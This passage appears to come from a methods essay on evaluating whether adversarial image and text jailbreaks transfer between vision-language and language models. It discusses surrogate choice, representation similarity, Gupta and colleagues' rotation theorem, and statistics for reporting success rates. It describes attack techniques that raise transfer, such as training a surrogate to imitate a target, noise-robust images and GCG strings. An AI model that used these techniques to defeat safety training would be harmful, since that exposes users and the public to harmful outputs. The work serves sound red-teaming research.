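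The gap is a difference in percentage points, so it depends heavily on the baseline. Unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Rates under attack were similar in all eleven categories, between 15% and 23%, so the gaps differ mostly because the baselines do. Maple and colleagues note that categories with high baselines have less room to rise, but that can't be the main reason the gaps differ, because a baseline of 20% still leaves 80 points. Each baseline comes from 24 requests to each of eight models, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses out of 192.

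The judge also adds uncertainty. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels on responses to attacks, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe responses 37.9% of the time, about twice the rate they measured under attack. The judge must therefore have made far fewer such errors in the main test, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to recognise. If it still wrongly flagged responses to attacks more often than responses to plain requests, some of the 7.57-point gap comes from the judge.

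## Choosing surrogate and target models

A control condition measures how much the image contributed on one model, but that contribution varies between models. Schaeffer and colleagues saw strong transfer only between near-copies of the same VLM, while Cui and colleagues' image worked on models from other developers. Cui and colleagues' better attack may explain the different results, or some models with different names may be similar internally.

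Gupta and colleagues make the fullest case that similarity between models determines whether an attack transfers. They argue that an attack on a model's input can transfer to other models, but an attack on its representation (the vectors it computes internally from the input) transfers only if both models arrange their representations in the same way.

### Two networks that compute the same function

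Their argument starts with a simple network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network, g, holds the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel:

g(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = f(x)

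So f and g give the same output for every input, including the x + δ produced by an input attack. The attack therefore transfers perfectly between them.

A representation attack leaves x alone and adds δ to the internal vector. In the first network this changes the output by w · δ. In the second it changes the output by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The two changes are equal for every δ only if the change of coordinates leaves the weight vector unchanged (Qᵀw = w). For example, if H = 2, w = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 0), the attack raises the first network's output by 1. If Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, Qδ is (0, 1) and the second network's output doesn't change. If Q is a rotation by 180 degrees, the second network's output falls by 1.

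Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection. For a given size of δ, the strongest attack on the first network points along w. The transfer ratio R, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is zero, because the attack is as likely to backfire as to work. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

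E|R| ≈ √( 2 / (πH) )

For H = 4,096, the vector length in many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is √(2 / 12,868) ≈ 0.012. About 1.2% of the effect remains, and half the time it has the wrong sign. Their bound limits the chance that at least 10% remains to less than three in a billion.

Under the formula, the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, H. The average size of the effect falls only as 1/√H, so quadrupling H halves it. The paper describes the size as falling exponentially, which isn't quite what the formula gives.

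Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. A bigger gap between the theorem and image jailbreaks is that pixels are inputs. If two VLMs computed the same function from picture and text to answer, the first half of the theorem would guarantee that image attacks transfer. The theorem therefore can't show that images behave like representation attacks. Gupta and colleagues argue by analogy that they do, regarding text as a VLM's real data and comparing an image, which reaches the language model as continuous vectors, to signals from a brain implant. This analogy has to be tested by experiment.

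### Attacks on inputs and on representations

They ran experiments on three kinds of model:

| Models | Where the attack acts | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image classifiers that differ only in random seed | Pixels | About as successful as on the attacked classifiers, or slightly less |
| The same ten classifiers | An internal layer | Little or no transfer |
| Eight language models from several developers | Vectors placed before the text | Almost no transfer |
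| Thirteen versions of one Llama 3 model | Vectors placed before the text | Consistent transfer, often as successful as on the surrogate |
| Sixteen Prismatic VLMs | A string of text after the request | From 0% to 100% success with a single string |
| Prismatic VLMs | Image vectors after the projector | Transfer |

The classifiers were ResNet18 networks with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Each attack had to make 20 pictures of one class look like another. Optimising on up to seven classifiers at once made no clear difference to transfer. Attacks on the earliest layer tested did occasionally transfer, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much there.

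This experiment is less convincing because the limit on the perturbation ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If that refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, even the smallest limit is about eight times the usual 8/255. That would leave room to draw something resembling the other class, which would transfer because other models would recognize it too.

The language-model experiments used five soft prompts per model, each made of 80 optimised vectors. These vectors enter the model directly and need not correspond to any text. Success varied a lot from run to run, even on the surrogate, and the paper lists this instability as a limitation.

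The thirteen Llama versions are more informative. They are a model with 3 billion parameters and twelve fine-tuned copies of it, saved at four points during fine-tuning on each of three datasets. The same kind of attack transferred well among them. So an attack on the representation can transfer, and closely related models are the obvious place to expect this.

Each text string for VLMs was optimised on two models and tested on the other 14. The strings tended to transfer better when the target had the same language model as a surrogate. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference, as expected, because the VLMs received no images in this test.

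### Measuring how alike two models are

Gupta and colleagues measured similarity by giving two models the same 100 inputs and comparing the vectors at one layer. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the vectors for input i, the average cosine is

(1/100) Σᵢ (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same directions and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. It requires vectors of equal length in both models. The other measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Stack the vectors into matrices A and B, and let K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ, so that K and L hold the dot products between all pairs of inputs. Then

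CKA = Tr(KL) / √( Tr(KK) · Tr(LL) )

CKA is high when inputs that lie close together in one model's representation space also lie close together in the other's, regardless of where in each space they lie. Rotating one model's representations therefore doesn't change CKA. If B = AQ for some rotation Q, then L = BBᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ = K, and CKA is 1. For example, suppose model A represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The average cosine similarity between the two models' representations of each input is 0, but CKA is 1.

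This matters because a rotation is exactly the case in which the theorem predicts that a representation attack will fail. CKA can't detect it. The measurements fit this:

| Pairs of language models | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |

A CKA of 0.99 is compatible with either row, so on its own it is poor evidence that a representation attack will transfer. The paper's formula also omits the centring step that CKA is named for. Unless the researchers had already subtracted the average vector, anything common to all the inputs would push CKA towards 1.

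For the VLMs, Gupta and colleagues compared representations of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures at several points between the input pixels and the answer. Directly after the projector, no two VLMs had similar representations. By the last layer, the representations were highly similar again among VLMs with the same language model. They then skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the image vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, and the researchers conclude that the projector stops ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring.

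The conclusion agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that an extra training stage for the projector was enough to stop transfer. The attack transfers even though it acts where the models look least alike, probably because the projectors map ordinary pictures to different vectors but the language models react similarly to any given vector. It is more useful for diagnosis than as a practical attack, since someone who can only send pictures can't insert arbitrary vectors after the projector.

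Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested similarity as a predictor of transfer on a much larger scale, though only for text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found its neighbours, the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt–neighbour pairs they share, divided by the number found in either model. If the models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Like CKA, this measure doesn't change when a model's representations are rotated.

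One study ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight language models, with ten responses per prompt, and compared all 380 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. The more similar the two models were, the better a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target. Predictions were never poor for highly similar pairs, but they were also good for some dissimilar pairs. Similarity therefore seems close to sufficient for this kind of transfer, but not necessary.

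Their main statistic is the chance that a prompt that works on the target was stronger on the surrogate than one that doesn't. A target that resists 99% of the prompts can still score highly if the other 1% were the strongest on the surrogate, so a high value doesn't mean a high success rate.

Angell and colleagues also increased similarity deliberately, by training a surrogate to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to imitate a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 common neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks from the trained surrogate transferred better in all three pairs they tried. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the target stayed the same. The training may also have helped transfer in ways other than raising similarity, but the method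 is useful to an attacker either way.

### Do images act like attacks on the representation?

Earlier papers reported that adversarial images transfer between VLMs. Gupta and colleagues list three ways in which those attacks differed from the ones that failed. Some of the images had recognisable content, such as writing. Some produced generally toxic text instead of making the model follow a harmful instruction. Others aimed at one particular output and were not universal. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which difference matters.

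The image that Cui and colleagues published four months later removes two of them. It is universal and makes models comply with specific requests, yet it still transferred to GLM-4.1V, another developer's model. The strict claim that such images don't transfer between separately developed VLMs therefore looks wrong. It could hold only if these models happen to have aligned representations, and neither paper compares the representations of these models.

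A looser version of the idea is more plausible. Different VLMs may compute nearly the same function on the letter-like shapes in Cui and colleagues' image, even if they respond quite differently to coloured static. The theorem predicts transfer wherever two models compute the same function, for both text and pixels. Transfer would then depend on whether the image contains something that both models have learned to interpret in the same way.

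This reading also covers misdescription attacks, because most models can recognise the picture the attacker chose. Its weakness is that anyone can call an image "input-like" after seeing it transfer. A fair test would measure, before trying the attack, whether two VLMs represent the constrained image more similarly than the unconstrained one.

The kind of similarity that matters probably depends on the attack's goal. For attacks that cause misdescriptions, it is mostly similarity between vision encoders. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a reproducibility study, found that attacks aiming at a chosen output transferred notably better between VLMs with similar encoders, such as from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, and very unevenly between others. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Different encoders rely on different regions of the same image, so a perturbation may be concentrated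 in regions that have little influence on another encoder. Malik and colleagues' transfer tests between encoders fit this pattern.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks failed to transfer even to VLMs that shared the surrogate's encoder, so the path from the encoder into the language model also seems to matter for jailbreaks.

### Text attacks often fail to transfer too

Text attacks often fail to transfer between language models, even though one might expect them to transfer easily because all the models have text data in common. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, optimised strings with GCG and tested them on 13 open-weight language models. They measured how much adding a string increased harmful responses to the same requests, and counted any decrease as zero. Counting decreases as zero can only exaggerate transfer, which makes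 their low numbers more believable.

Three groups of surrogates that had produced transferable strings in the original GCG study gave inconsistent results. Some strings worked on MPT-7B-Chat or Guanaco, but the average rise was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B. These last three models had gone through preference training, in which developers train a model on comparisons between better and worse responses. Strings didn't even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which have the same developer and much the same training.

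The attack may explain part of the failure. Strings optimised directly on Llama 2 13B Chat raised its rate of harmful responses by only 4 points on average. Two of the three strings optimised on both Llama 2 models together produced no harmful responses from either. A string that fails on its own surrogate is a poor test of transfer. Meade and colleagues describe these models as extremely hard to jailbreak, but Beyer and colleagues achieved a much higher success rate on Llama 2 with the same method, using a separate string for each request. A universal string has to work for all 25 requests in the optimisation set and be found within 24 hours of computing.

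Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much less robust to attacks than their behaviour without an attack suggested. For example, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on conversations with answers from Llama 2 Chat. Without an attack, it gave harmful responses to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling model. Yet attack strings began to work on it within the first few optimisation steps.

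These results reduce the contrast that Gupta and colleagues draw but don't remove it. Turning a language model into a VLM can weaken its refusals, so the Prismatic VLMs may be unusually easy targets for text attacks. But image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models from the same suite, so weak safety training can't be the whole reason the text attacks succeeded.

### One attack on different sets of targets

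Wang and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned models show how much the choice of targets can change a result. The table gives their results for Qwen2-VL 7B and four versions of it fine-tuned on the same safety data. The four versions differ only in which parts of the model the fine-tuning changed. In the standard image, the attack could change each pixel by up to 64 levels.

| Model | Parts changed by fine-tuning | Standard image | Improved attack |
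|---|---|---|---|
| Original (surrogate) | None | 97.18% | 99.68% |
| Version 1 | Language model | 70.83% | 93.08% |
| Version 2 | Language model and projector | 65.26% | 92.63% |
| Version 3 | Language model and vision encoder | 0.00% | 89.23% |
| Version 4 | All three | 0.00% | 86.54% |

Testing the standard image only on versions 1 and 2 would give a transfer rate of 68%. Testing it only on versions 3 and 4 would give 0%, and testing it on all four would give 34%. Adding the original model, which is a surrogate and not a target, would raise the four-version average to 47%. All of these figures come from the same image, judge and set of requests, and a reader told only that the targets were "fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL" couldn't tell which figure to expect.

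The improved attack averages 90% on the four versions but transferred poorly to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Researchers who tested only those two targets would have concluded that the attack was a failure.

The table also suggests that transfer depends on both the attack and the similarity between the models. In the standard image's column, success falls from 71% to zero as the encoder changes, even though the attack stays the same. In the last row, changing the attack raises success from zero to 87% on the same models. Without random noise in the encoder's weights, the image and the extra instruction together succeeded on 1.92% of requests on version 4, the same rate as the instruction alone.

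Transfer therefore depends on both the attack and the similarity between the models, and the two interact. The noise made the image robust to the changes that fine-tuning makes to the encoder, but not to the changes in a new generation of model. Two models are similar enough for transfer if the attack still works despite their differences, and a better attack works across larger differences.

### Rules for choosing models

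For each pair of surrogate and target, a study should state whether the models share a vision encoder, projector design, language model and training data, and whether one was derived from the other. Naming the encoder isn't enough, since versions 1 and 3 above started with the same one, so the study should also state which parts later training changed.

Lineage also affects how well text attacks transfer. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) optimised GCG strings on several public language models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The strings consistently worked best on models fine-tuned from the one they were optimised on. A simple classifier could also use the public model's internal vectors to predict which strings would transfer.

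**Grade the targets by distance from the surrogate.** A study should include several degrees of relationship and keep their results apart. With Qwen2-VL 7B as the surrogate, the range could look like this:

| Relationship | Example of a target | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy with the same encoder | Qwen2-VL with a retrained language model | The attack survives light customisation |
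| Fine-tuned copy with a retrained encoder | Qwen2-VL after full fine-tuning | Companies that customise the public model inherit the weakness |
| Next generation from the same developer | Qwen2.5-VL | The weakness survives a new round of training |
| Another developer's model with a part in common | A VLM built on the Qwen2 language model | The common part may carry the weakness |
| Another developer's model with no known common parts | GLM-4.1V | The attack exploits something more general |

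An average over all five rows would mostly reflect how many targets the researcher chose from each. Results can vary widely even among targets outside the surrogate's direct line. Cui and colleagues' AdvBench results average 82% on LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat but 30% on Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V.

Similarity scores can supplement these grades but not replace them. Average cosine similarity works only for vectors of equal length, and CKA doesn't detect rotations. Gupta and colleagues describe both as heuristics that nobody has shown to be sufficient for predicting transfer. Researchers who use a score should compute it before running the attack. Otherwise, they can too easily find a measure by which the models look dissimilar wherever transfer failed.

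Closed models are hard to place in the table because outsiders rarely know what they are built from. Meade and colleagues add that a developer may have patched a closed model against a known attack, or put filters around it, without telling anyone. They report results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but draw few conclusions from them.

**The targets should include models with real safety training and low baseline compliance rates.** If a model already complies with harmful requests, an adversarial image can't raise its compliance rate much. But a low baseline doesn't prove that safety training was thorough, as the fine-tuned Llama 2 model showed. A good set therefore includes both preference-trained models and models that learned to refuse from examples, and the study should state how each was trained.

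Fine-tuned targets need a new no-attack baseline, even if the original model's was low. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model of Qwen2-VL 7B on general-purpose data, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0.38% to 45.38% without any attack. Any attack would therefore appear more successful on the fine-tuned version than on the original.

Testing with several surrogates helps to show whether a low success rate is due to the target or the surrogate. A target that resists adversarial images from every surrogate is more likely to be robust, while a surrogate whose images fail against every target is probably a bad choice. Cui and colleagues tested several surrogates and found one that was clearly weaker than the rest. It is also worth testing transfer in both directions, because attacks that transfer from model A to model B may not transfer from B to A.

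Each surrogate's success rate should appear next to its transfer results so that readers can discount attacks that failed on the surrogate, such as some of Meade and colleagues' strings.

**The targets should not be used to tune the attack.** Researchers adjust step sizes, penalties and stopping points until an attack works. If they judge this by the success rate on the targets, they are in effect optimising on the targets. Suppose the true rate on a target is 10% whatever the setting, and a researcher tries ten settings with 100 requests each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points, so if the results are independent, the best of the ten will be about 15% on average, with the extra 5 points due entirely to selection.

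This can happen without intent to cheat. Cui and colleagues compared different strengths of their smoothness penalty on two models that are also targets in their main results. If they chose the final setting from that comparison, the rates for those two models are probably a little too high.

Tan and colleagues' study uses a cleaner threat model, in which the attacker receives no feedback from the target, not even a refusal, while building the attack. The attacker can instead fine-tune the public model on unrelated tasks and practise on the resulting models as substitutes for the target. Evaluators can do the same by setting aside some models for development and trying the finished attack once on the rest. The development models shouldn't be closely related to the final targets, or the two groups won't really be separate.

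**Studies should use current model families.** Old models remain in use because researchers want to compare their results with those of earlier studies. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) follows earlier work in using ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, which date from 2021 or 2022, as its main surrogates and targets. It also adds newer targets, including Qwen2.5-VL and small versions of GPT-5.

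Results on old models could overstate or understate transfer between new ones. Stronger safety training should make jailbreaks harder to transfer, but Gupta et al. and Angell et al. both cite the hypothesis that models develop more similar representations as they grow, which would make transfer easier. In Angell et al.'s data, similarity was more closely linked to transfer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The set should also include at least one model without a separate vision encoder, because its results can't be attributed to the projector and Gupta et al. did not test such designs.

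An older model is sometimes worth keeping. Wang and colleagues avoided Qwen2.5-VL as their surrogate because its training data might already have included the datasets they wanted to use for fine-tuning. Including one or two older models also lets researchers check a new attack against published results. Older models shouldn't be the only targets, though, because the study would then mostly describe models that few people still run.

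## Reporting results across many models

Tests across the chosen surrogates and targets produce a matrix of success rates. Most readers will remember only one number from it, and that number depends heavily on which cells the researchers average.

The matrix below is invented. Each cell shows how often an image optimised on the surrogate in that row succeeded on the target in that column. Model A2 is a fine-tuned copy of A1, while B and C come from two other developers. All four models refuse every request when given an ordinary photograph.

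| Surrogate | Target A1 | Target A2 | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| A2 | 70% | 90% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

### One matrix, seven headlines

| Cells | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Mean | 32% |
| The 12 off the diagonal | Mean | 19% |
| The 10 between unrelated models | Mean | 10% |
| The same 10 | Median | 5% |
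| Unrelated surrogates on C, the most vulnerable target | Mean | 27% |
| Unrelated surrogates on B, the most resistant target | Mean | 0% |
| The 10 between unrelated models | Highest cell | 40% |

The first figure includes the four white-box cells on the diagonal, so it isn't a transfer rate. The second mostly reflects the close relationship between A1 and A2. The 10% is also misleading, because C accounts for 80 of the 100 percentage points in those ten cells. Without C as a target, the mean is 3%. No single average shows that the images transfer to C but hardly to any other unrelated model.

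In some studies the choice of summary statistic matters much less. Nie and colleagues tested their misdescription attack on 24 targets and found a mean success rate of 80% and a median of 81%. The range still adds information, because the rate was 96% on LLaVA 1.6 but only 49% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

Some researchers divide transfer by white-box success to show how much of an image's effect carries over to another model. In the invented matrix, A1's image averages 20% on unrelated targets, which is 22% of its white-box rate of 90%. B's image averages 10%, which is 50% of its white-box rate of 20%. B looks like the better surrogate by this ratio, although an attacker would succeed twice as often on unrelated targets with A1.

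The ratio is also unstable when white-box success is low. If B's 20% came from 100 requests, its true white-box rate could plausibly be between 13% and 29%. Even if the 10% were exact, the ratio could then range from 34% to 79%. Dividing by the target's white-box rate instead shows how the transferred image's success compares with that of a white-box attack on the target. For A1's image on C, that is 40/80, or half. Either ratio can be useful alongside the original rates, but not as a replacement for them.

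### The precision of one cell

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n requests, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above it. For 75 successes in 150 requests, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points and the interval is about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues give this example and cite published jailbreak evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. With 40 requests, a rate of 50% has a margin of about 15 points on either side.

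The standard error formula is unreliable when the success rate is near zero, as it is in many transfer results. If none of 100 requests succeed, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certain to be 0%. For zero successes in n requests, an exact calculation puts the upper 95% limit at about 3/n, so the true rate in this example could be as high as 3%.

The formula also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. If half of 100 responses score 0.25 and the other half score 0.75, it gives a standard error of 0.05, but the standard error calculated from the actual spread of the scores is 0.025. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on Llama 3, where it would tend to make the confidence intervals too wide.

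These intervals cover only random error. Chouldechova and colleagues focus mainly on errors that no sample size can fix, such as those from a judge that treats two models differently.

### Comparing two models on the same requests

Suppose an image succeeds on 60 of 100 requests with one model and on 50 of 100 with another. If the two sets of requests were separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be

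√( 0.6 · 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 · 0.5 / 100 ) = 0.07

The gap of 10 points would then have an interval from −4 to 24, which is compatible with no difference at all. But researchers usually send both models the same requests, and a paired test uses this. It looks at the difference on each request, so requests that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise. The three columns below all have the same totals of 60 and 50:

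| Outcome | Unrelated results | Moderate agreement | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on both models | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Success on the first only | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Success on the second only | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Failure on both | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| 95% interval for the gap, in points | −3.7 to 23.7 | 1.5 to 18.5 | 4.1 to 15.9 |

In the last two columns, the same gap of 10 points is evidence of a real difference. The better precision needs no extra tests, only the result for each request. Miller recommends publishing the correlation r between the two models' scores as well. Readers who have only the two standard errors can then calculate the paired one:

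SE of the gap = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂ )

### What each kind of repeat measures

Sending more requests makes the estimate in a cell more precise, but it can't show whether a second image from the same surrogate would transfer as well. A transfer result has at least four sources of variation, and each needs its own repeats.

| Source of variation | What to repeat | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
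| Requests | Test more requests | Does the image work on other requests? |
| Sampled responses | Sample more responses to the same request and image | Would the same test give the same result again? |
| Optimisation | Make new images from other random starts | Does the attack work reliably, or was one image lucky? |
| Models | Add surrogates and targets | Does the finding extend to other models? |

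For one surrogate and one target, with R images, n requests and K responses to each combination, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

σ²(images) / R + σ²(requests) / n + σ²(responses) / (R · n · K)

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.15 across images, 0.3 across requests and 0.4 across repeated responses to the same request. Testing one image on 1,000 requests, with one response to each, gives a standard error of 15 points, nearly all of it from using a single image. Testing five images on the same 100 requests, with two responses to each, also takes 1,000 responses but lowers the standard error to 7.5 points. It requires four more optimisation runs. In the first design, an interval based only on the 1,000 requests would be about 3 points either way, which is accurate for that image but far too narrow for the attack.

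Extra responses per request are most useful when the number of requests is fixed. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. This requires averaging the scores of each model's ten answers to a question before running the test, because treating them as 1,980 separate questions would make the result look much more precise than it is.

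Researchers often avoid random variation between responses by having the model choose the most probable token at every step. Beyer and colleagues call this the usual practice in jailbreak research but consider it unrealistic because deployed chatbots normally sample their answers.

Turning off random sampling doesn't necessarily make the results more precise. Miller considers one-word answers where the chance of success varies across questions, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one random answer per question, the questions contribute 1/12 to the variance and the sampling contributes 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Without random sampling, the model always succeeds on questions where its chance was above one half and always fails on the rest. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from the questions, so repeated answers can't reduce it.

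### Chance findings in a large matrix

If a researcher optimises images on 30 surrogates and tries each on 40 other models, the results matrix has 1,200 cells, roughly the scale of the single-model attacks by Schaeffer and colleagues. If no image had any effect and the researcher tested each cell at the 5% level, about 60 cells would still be statistically significant by chance. A paper that showed a few of those 60 could make a useless attack appear to transfer.

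The false findings would probably cluster by target, because all 30 cells for a target normally share one control measurement. If the target by chance refuses unusually often in the control condition, every surrogate's image will seem to raise the attack success rate on that target. Repeating the control reduces this problem.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 1,200 cells has to pass at about 0.004%. With 100 requests, a control rate of 10% and an unpaired test, this raises the gain needed from about 10 percentage points to about 24, so the correction would miss a lot of real transfer. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the cells that pass, which suits a search for promising pairs of models. If 150 of the 1,200 cells pass the uncorrected test and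 chance accounts for about 60 of them, up to 40% of the apparent findings are false.

A second round of tests on new requests is easier to explain than either correction. Of 60 cells that passed by chance, only about three should pass again at the 5% level, provided the researcher also repeats the control. Beyer and colleagues propose that new datasets come with a small fixed subset for development and a full set for the main claims. With such a dataset, a researcher could screen all 1,200 cells on the small subset and then test the promising ones on requests outside it.

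A researcher who chooses a single comparison in advance, such as the average gain on unrelated targets, doesn't need to correct it for multiple comparisons. The other cells can then serve as exploratory results, as long as the paper labels them that way.

### Models from the same family

Twelve targets sound like a broad test, but if they come from three families of four, they may provide little more information than four unrelated models. Related models tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between results within a family is ρ and each family has c members, then m models are worth about

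m / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 12, c = 4 and ρ = 0.6, this is 12 / 2.8 ≈ 4.3. If success rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average is 12 points, not the 7 that the usual formula gives for 12 independent models. Adding more members to the same three families hardly helps, because even a hundred in each would be worth only about five independent models.

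Miller works out the correction for related questions, but the same reasoning applies to families of models. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. With only three model families, the correction is itself unreliable, so it is safer to average within each family and work with the three averages. If those were 5%, 10% and 45%, their mean would be 20%, and a 95% interval based on three values would extend about 54 points in each direction. Such a study can describe its three families, but it provides little evidence about VLMs in general.

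The correlation isn't perfect, so a result for one model doesn't measure the rest of its family, as Nie and colleagues warn. They used the older attack by Li and colleagues and recorded similar rates on two Llama models (55.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and 57.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision) but different rates on two Qwen models (40.9% for Qwen3.5 and 57.8% for Qwen3-VL). Family boundaries are also debatable, since VLMs from different developers may share a vision encoder.

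Results for different models are also not statistically independent when the models receive the same test pictures. Nie and colleagues compared schedules for the random variation their attack adds to the encoders. Across six models, their chosen schedule averaged 81.4% and the best alternative 75.8%. The alternatives' rates on each model are all whole percentages, which suggests they come from 100 pairs of pictures, compared with 1,000 for the chosen schedule.

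If the alternative's 600 results were independent, the margin of error on the 5.6-point gap would be about 3.6 points, well below the gap itself. If a pair that failed on one model failed on all six, there would be only 100 independent results, and the margin would be about 8.7 points. The actual margin is probably between these two, so it is uncertain whether the chosen schedule is better. The advantage over the older attack is much larger and holds on all 24 models, so it isn't subject to the same doubt.

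### Reporting a failure to transfer

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the image has no effect or that the test was too small to detect one, so the paper should state the smallest effect the test could have detected. With a control rate of 5%, one response per request and no pairing, a test on 100 requests has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 12 points. With 1,000 requests, it has the same chance of detecting a rise of about 3 points.

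Schaeffer and colleagues used three sets of requests, two of which have 104 test requests each. For yes-or-no outcomes and a control rate of 15%, a single comparison of that size could reliably detect only rises of about 16 percentage points or more. Their ratings probably vary somewhat less than yes-or-no outcomes, which would make the test more sensitive, but a single comparison still can't rule out modest transfer. However, they found little or no effect for any of the 30 surrogates, so a general rise of about 16 points is very unlikely.

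After the test, the confidence interval is more informative than the smallest detectable effect. If the average gain is 1 point, an interval from −2 to 4 rules out large transfer, but an interval from −15 to 17 rules out very little. Researchers can also decide before the test what gain would matter in practice, say 5 points, and call transfer negligible only if the whole interval lies below that threshold.

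The second requirement is to show that the attack worked on its surrogate when tested on requests not used in the optimisation. Including near-copies of the surrogate among the targets, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, can also show that the method detects transfer where it exists.

The paper should also list the attacks the researchers tried, including those they abandoned, because ten failures with one optimisation method are weaker evidence than ten failures with different methods.

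A good summary of a null result could therefore be short. For example, it could state that images from one named attack succeeded on 90% of new requests on their surrogates but raised success on eight unrelated targets by 1 percentage point (95% interval −2 to 4), and that a second attack failed on its own surrogate and so provided no evidence about transfer.

### Records that let others recompute the results

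Most of these calculations require more than the published percentages. Nie and colleagues list what someone would need to repeat their evaluation: the sampled image pairs, captions used in the optimisation, random seeds, model checkpoint or API version, inference settings and raw responses. For jailbreaks, the records should also include the full text of each request and responses to the control image.

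| Record | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Result for every model, image, request and response | Recalculate averages, intervals and paired tests |
| Raw responses, with and without the attack | Apply another judge and recalculate the gain |
| Seeds, settings and loss at each step | Check whether the optimisation had levelled off and repeat it |
| Exact model version, numerical precision, chat template and image processing | Run the same model in the same way |
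| Finished image files | Test the images on models released later |

Exact model identifiers matter because short names are easy to mix up. In the paper by Nie and colleagues, the main results refer to Grok 4.3, but the list of model identifiers gives a version of Grok 4.1, so a reader can't be sure which model produced the results.

They also ran only seven models from downloaded weights. They reached the others, including open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. A hosting company can change a model's settings without notice. Researchers who download the weights can keep the same copy indefinitely, so local copies are worth running in a comparison of open-weight models whenever the hardware allows it.

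Even fixed weights and seeds don't guarantee identical responses. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a shared toolkit for attacks on language models, notes that some chat templates insert the current date, so the model's input changes each day. It also notes that results can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the software processes together.

When the standard software ran Llama 3.1 8B on requests of different lengths in one batch, only 19% of the responses matched those it gave when it processed the requests singly, even though it always chose the most probable token. The toolkit's own code raised this to 71%. Researchers making a paired comparison could mistake such differences for effects of the attack, so they should process the attack and the control in the same way.

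The toolkit saves the complete sequence of tokens the model received, along with the settings, the responses, each judge's scores, and the loss and computing time at every step. It includes 12 attacks and 13 judges, supports repeated sampling, and counts the computation used to find an attack separately from that used to sample responses. However, it covers only language models, and none of its attacks optimises an image. VLM researchers could still use its judges, which come as a separate package, and extend its log format to record the image file, pixel limit and image processing.

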